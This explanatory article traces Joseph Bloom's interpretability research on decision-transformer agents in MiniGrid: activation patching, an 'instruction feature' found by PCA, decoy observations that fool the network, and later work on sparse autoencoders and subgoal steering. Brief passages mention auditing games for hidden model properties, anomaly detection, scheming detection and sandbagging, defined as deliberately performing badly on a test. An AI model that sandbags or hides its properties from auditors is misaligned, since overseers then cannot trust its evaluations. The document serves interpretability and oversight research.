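### What Bloom proposed

Several of the next steps address these weaknesses. Bloom wanted to try activation patching and to check how the heads and the MLP work together. He wanted recordings from a better range of players, because learning to simulate many agents is harder than learning to copy one. He also planned rooms where the goal moved and the colours changed, which he thought would be good for testing the diversity hypothesis.

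He expected to move from MiniGrid to harder tasks, starting with ProcGen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels that includes CoinRun. He then planned to use Atari games, followed by the tasks used to train Gato, DeepMind's general-purpose agent model.

Other proposals would use decision transformers to test safety methods. In an auditing game, one team trains a model with a hidden property and another tries to discover it. Model editing would alter the network by hand, perhaps to correct a misgeneralised goal or the S-shaped calibration curve. Anomaly detection would check the network's internal values during play and flag a suspicious decision before the agent acted on it. Bloom thought anomaly detection worth pursuing because none of the methods in his study would have caught strange edge cases.

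He also wanted to practise retargeting the search. One of his funders, the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on AI safety and other long-term risks, gave him $50,000 to continue. Thomas Larsen assessed the grant in the fund's payout report, *April 2023* (2023), by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues. Larsen was excited about the preference directions and called them a useful initial step towards retargeting the search, but thought it critical to understand more about the circuits that do the optimising.

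That reservation matters because a preference direction belongs to the network's output layer. Any network that calculates its logits with a linear map has such directions, whether or not it represents a goal. Pushing the residual stream far enough along the forward/right direction would make the agent prefer stepping forward to turning right, whatever was in front of it. Retargeting requires a direction that represents what the agent is heading for, and a network has little need to learn such a direction in a game with one goal in a fixed corner.

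### MemoryDT

Bloom introduced his second model in May 2023, in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*. It plays MiniGrid's Memory task, in which the agent starts at one end of a corridor with either a key or a ball on its left. This object is the instruction. At the far end are a key on one side and a ball on the other, and the agent earns a reward by going to the one that matches the instruction. Going to the wrong one ends the episode with a reward of 0. Only the instruction and the arrangement of the two targets vary, which gives four versions of the game. When the agent has to choose, the instruction is behind it and out of view, so the network must use an earlier observation.

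MemoryDT has three layers with eight heads each and a 256-dimensional residual stream. It uses layer normalisation, which Bloom wished he could have avoided. Its context of 26 tokens covers nine timesteps of three tokens each (RTG, observation and action), minus the final action, which the model has yet to choose. Unlike the first model, it has one-hot inputs.

Bloom chose the mixture of players more carefully this time. He trained a PPO agent until it solved the task reliably, then recorded 24,000 episodes, a third of them at temperature 1 and the rest at temperature 5. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax. If one action's logit is 5 higher than another's, the agent is about 148 times as likely to choose it at temperature 1, but only 2.7 times as likely at temperature 5. At temperature 5 the agent often strays from its route, and in some episodes it recovers. The better sampling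 did not fix the calibration. MemoryDT can succeed or fail on request, but like the first model it has not learned how the RTG relates to the time taken.

With a target of about 0.9, the agent normally walks to the end of the corridor, turns to the matching object and steps forward. With a target of 0, it goes to the other object. Bloom found one exception at a high target, when the instruction is a key and the agent has the key on its left and the ball on its right. In this case the network does not clearly favor one action. If the agent always takes the most probable action, it turns right twice, sees the instruction again and turns right a third time. It then faces the key, as it would have after a single left turn, and collects the reward.

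Bloom tried activation patching on this case. He changed the instruction from a key to a ball, copied internal values between the two runs, and measured how much of the change in the left-minus-right logit each copied part accounted for. Information about the instruction went directly from the first observation to the one from which the network chooses its turn. When he changed the target instead, patching one MLP recovered 87% of the effect and patching the next recovered none. He found this so odd that he wondered whether he had made a mistake. He called the analysis mostly "model psychology" and wrote that he had no well-understood circuits yet.

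### The instruction direction

In October, Bloom and Jay Bailey, a former software engineer who had joined the project, published *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*. They studied the learned vectors for the inputs instead of tracing circuits. Because the inputs are one-hot, the observation token is the sum of the vectors for everything in view.

No input marks an object as the instruction. The agent can see the instruction from several places, such as the starting position or the end of the corridor when it looks back, and each view puts the object in a different square. Bloom and Bailey found that the vectors for keys in these squares tended to point in similar directions, while the vectors for balls in the same squares pointed roughly the opposite way. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The main direction accounted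 for about 60% of the variation and separated keys from balls regardless of the square. They called this direction the instruction feature.

If this direction is how the network recognises the instruction, simple arithmetic suggests a way to fool it. Let v be the direction, and suppose that a key in the instruction's usual square adds p to the dot product of v with the observation token, while a ball there adds −p. Replacing the key with a ball then changes the dot product by −2p. Suppose we leave the key in place and add balls to other squares where the instruction sometimes appears. If each ball also adds about −p, then

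- one decoy gives p − p = 0, so the direction no longer indicates either object
- two decoys give p − 2p = −p, the same as a real swap.

Bloom and Bailey therefore predicted that two decoys would make the network act almost as if the instruction had changed. They edited the first observation and measured the left-minus-right logit four steps later, when the agent has to turn. They tested eight cases, covering both instructions, both arrangements of the targets, and target returns of 0 and 0.892. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the full effect of a real swap. Two decoys mostly scored between 0.80 and 0.90, and the highest score was 0.92.

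This is stronger evidence than the ablations of the first model. Bloom and Bailey used the weights to predict an unusual result, tested that prediction against two controls, and used observations that never occurred in the training data.

The decoys could have worked for another reason, because only part of each added vector lies along v. To check, Bloom and Bailey changed the observation token along v directly, without adding any objects. The left-minus-right logit followed much the same curves as it had with the decoys, and they concluded that the instruction feature entirely explains the decoys' effect. The similarity makes that plausible, although they compared plots and did not report a measure of how closely the curves matched. The two decoys together also moved the token less far along v than a real swap did, which suggests why their effect fell short of a full swap's.

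The same decoys also worked on a variant of MemoryDT that was trained on the same data but had a different kind of MLP, and some had more effect than a real swap. Bloom and Bailey did not find this surprising, because the two models are so similar.

Single decoys worked less predictably. If the effect were linear, each decoy should have produced about half of it, but this happened in only about half the cases. In one case, adding a key in one square scored 0.43 and adding it in another scored 0.03. The network's use of the instruction is therefore more complex than a simple sum, and Bloom and Bailey thought the network might use different mechanisms in different situations.

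### The missing XOR rule

The task can be solved with exclusive or (XOR). The instruction and the arrangement of the key and ball each have two possible values, and the correct turn depends only on whether those values match. Changing either one should therefore reverse the agent's preference between left and right. MemoryDT mostly behaves this way, and mostly prefers the opposite turn when the target return is 0. But with the key on the left, the ball on the right and a target return of 0.892, changing the instruction does not reverse its preference.

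Bloom and Bailey left this for future work, but the habit of looking back probably explains it. If the instruction is a ball, the agent should turn right to reach the ball. If it is a key, the agent slightly prefers to turn right anyway, to look at the instruction again. The patching results from the May post fit this explanation. The left-minus-right logit was −8.275 with a ball as the instruction and −0.066 with a key, so the network favoured "right" both times. (Bloom labelled those runs as having a target of 0, but his description of the agent's behaviour suggests that it was 0.90.)

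### What the second model added

MemoryDT is larger than the first model and has a longer memory, but the October experiment avoids much of this extra complexity. The instruction direction is in the learned input vectors, before the first layer, where Bloom and Bailey had deliberately made the token a simple sum. They showed that the direction affects the agent's choice, but they didn't show how the three layers use it. In the comments on the October post, Bloom said the investigation treated the circuits as a black box.

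The experiment is somewhat reassuring about Bloom's tuning of the first model. Weight decay did not apply to MemoryDT's input vectors, so at least this interpretable structure formed without direct pressure from it.

Changing one direction in the second model can make the agent prefer the other object, which is closer to retargeting the search than anything in the first study. But the direction represents what the agent saw at the start, so changing it is more like giving the agent a false instruction than a new aim. The agent still follows its rule of going to the matching object.

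The two posts on MemoryDT carried out some of Bloom's proposals and left others untouched:

| Proposal | Progress with MemoryDT |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | Done, as a first exploration |
| Better-sampled data | Done, with a known mixture of two versions of one agent |
| More varied games | Partly done: the instruction and targets vary, but not the layout |
| Harder tasks | Partly done: the game requires memory, but it is still in MiniGrid |
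| Model editing | Partly done: internal values changed during a run, but not the weights |
| Retargeting the search | Partly done: the instruction changed, but not the rule for using it |
| Auditing games | None reported |
| Anomaly detection | None reported, though suggested again as a defence against adversarial inputs |
| Testing the diversity hypothesis | None reported |

### Why Bloom moved on

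In a progress update on Manifund, a site where donors fund individual projects, Bloom explained his decision to leave the project. The work had gone more slowly than he expected. Before the October post, he and Bailey had tried to find circuits and got several negative results. This was difficult partly because the network spread its processing over many components, and partly because of superposition, in which a network stores features in overlapping directions. MemoryDT had a lot of superposition despite having plenty of capacity, and Bloom wrote that his intuitions about this had been somewhat flawed.

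Progress elsewhere also weakened the case for continuing, because the project was a heavy bet that language models would be harder to interpret than they turned out to be. Other researchers gave some positive feedback but suggested that the slow progress might be a reason to change direction. Bloom did not feel he could claim that the work had "moved the needle" much on alignment or interpretability, though he thought its results fitted well with other researchers' findings.

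Bloom moved to sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite another network's internal values as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. People can often understand these features, so Bloom saw this as a way to learn what concepts a model uses, which he considered necessary for reasoning well about its goals. In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024), he released 12 sparse autoencoders, each with about 25,000 features, for a small language model. He again named retargeting the search and anomaly detection among the possible uses.

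Bloom later co-founded Decode Research, which builds tools for interpretability research. According to Bloom's LessWrong profile, he now runs the Model Transparency workstream at the UK AI Security Institute, which studies how to monitor and audit AI systems and how to prevent or detect scheming. MATS lists *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* among his team's recent publications, so he did return to auditing games, though outside this project. (Sandbagging is deliberately performing badly on a test.)

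### Later work on navigation and subgoals

Other researchers have since applied similar methods to harder navigation tasks. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) studied TaxiGPT, a transformer trained on random walks through Manhattan. Its mistakes had led others to think its internal map was incoherent. Beckmann and colleagues found that it represents streets and intersections, tracks its position and uses a "goal compass" to navigate. They traced the mistakes to superposition, which makes the features for different intersections interfere with one another, so the model loses track of its position.

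This suggests that researchers can find representations of a goal in much larger environments than Bloom's corridor, even when superposition makes the model unreliable. They may still not find the search process Bloom hoped to retarget, because a model can move toward its goal without comparing possible routes.

*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) is more directly relevant to changing an agent's aim. A linear decoder could identify a pretrained sequence model's subgoals from its residual stream in the middle through final layers. A small controller inserted in the middle of the network worked best for steering the model towards chosen subgoals. The controller is trained, so its success shows that researchers can redirect such a model from the inside without first working out its circuits.

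*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) states that existing work on language-model agents is limited to toy environments or static settings, and that the mechanisms behind the agents' failures in realistic environments are largely unknown.
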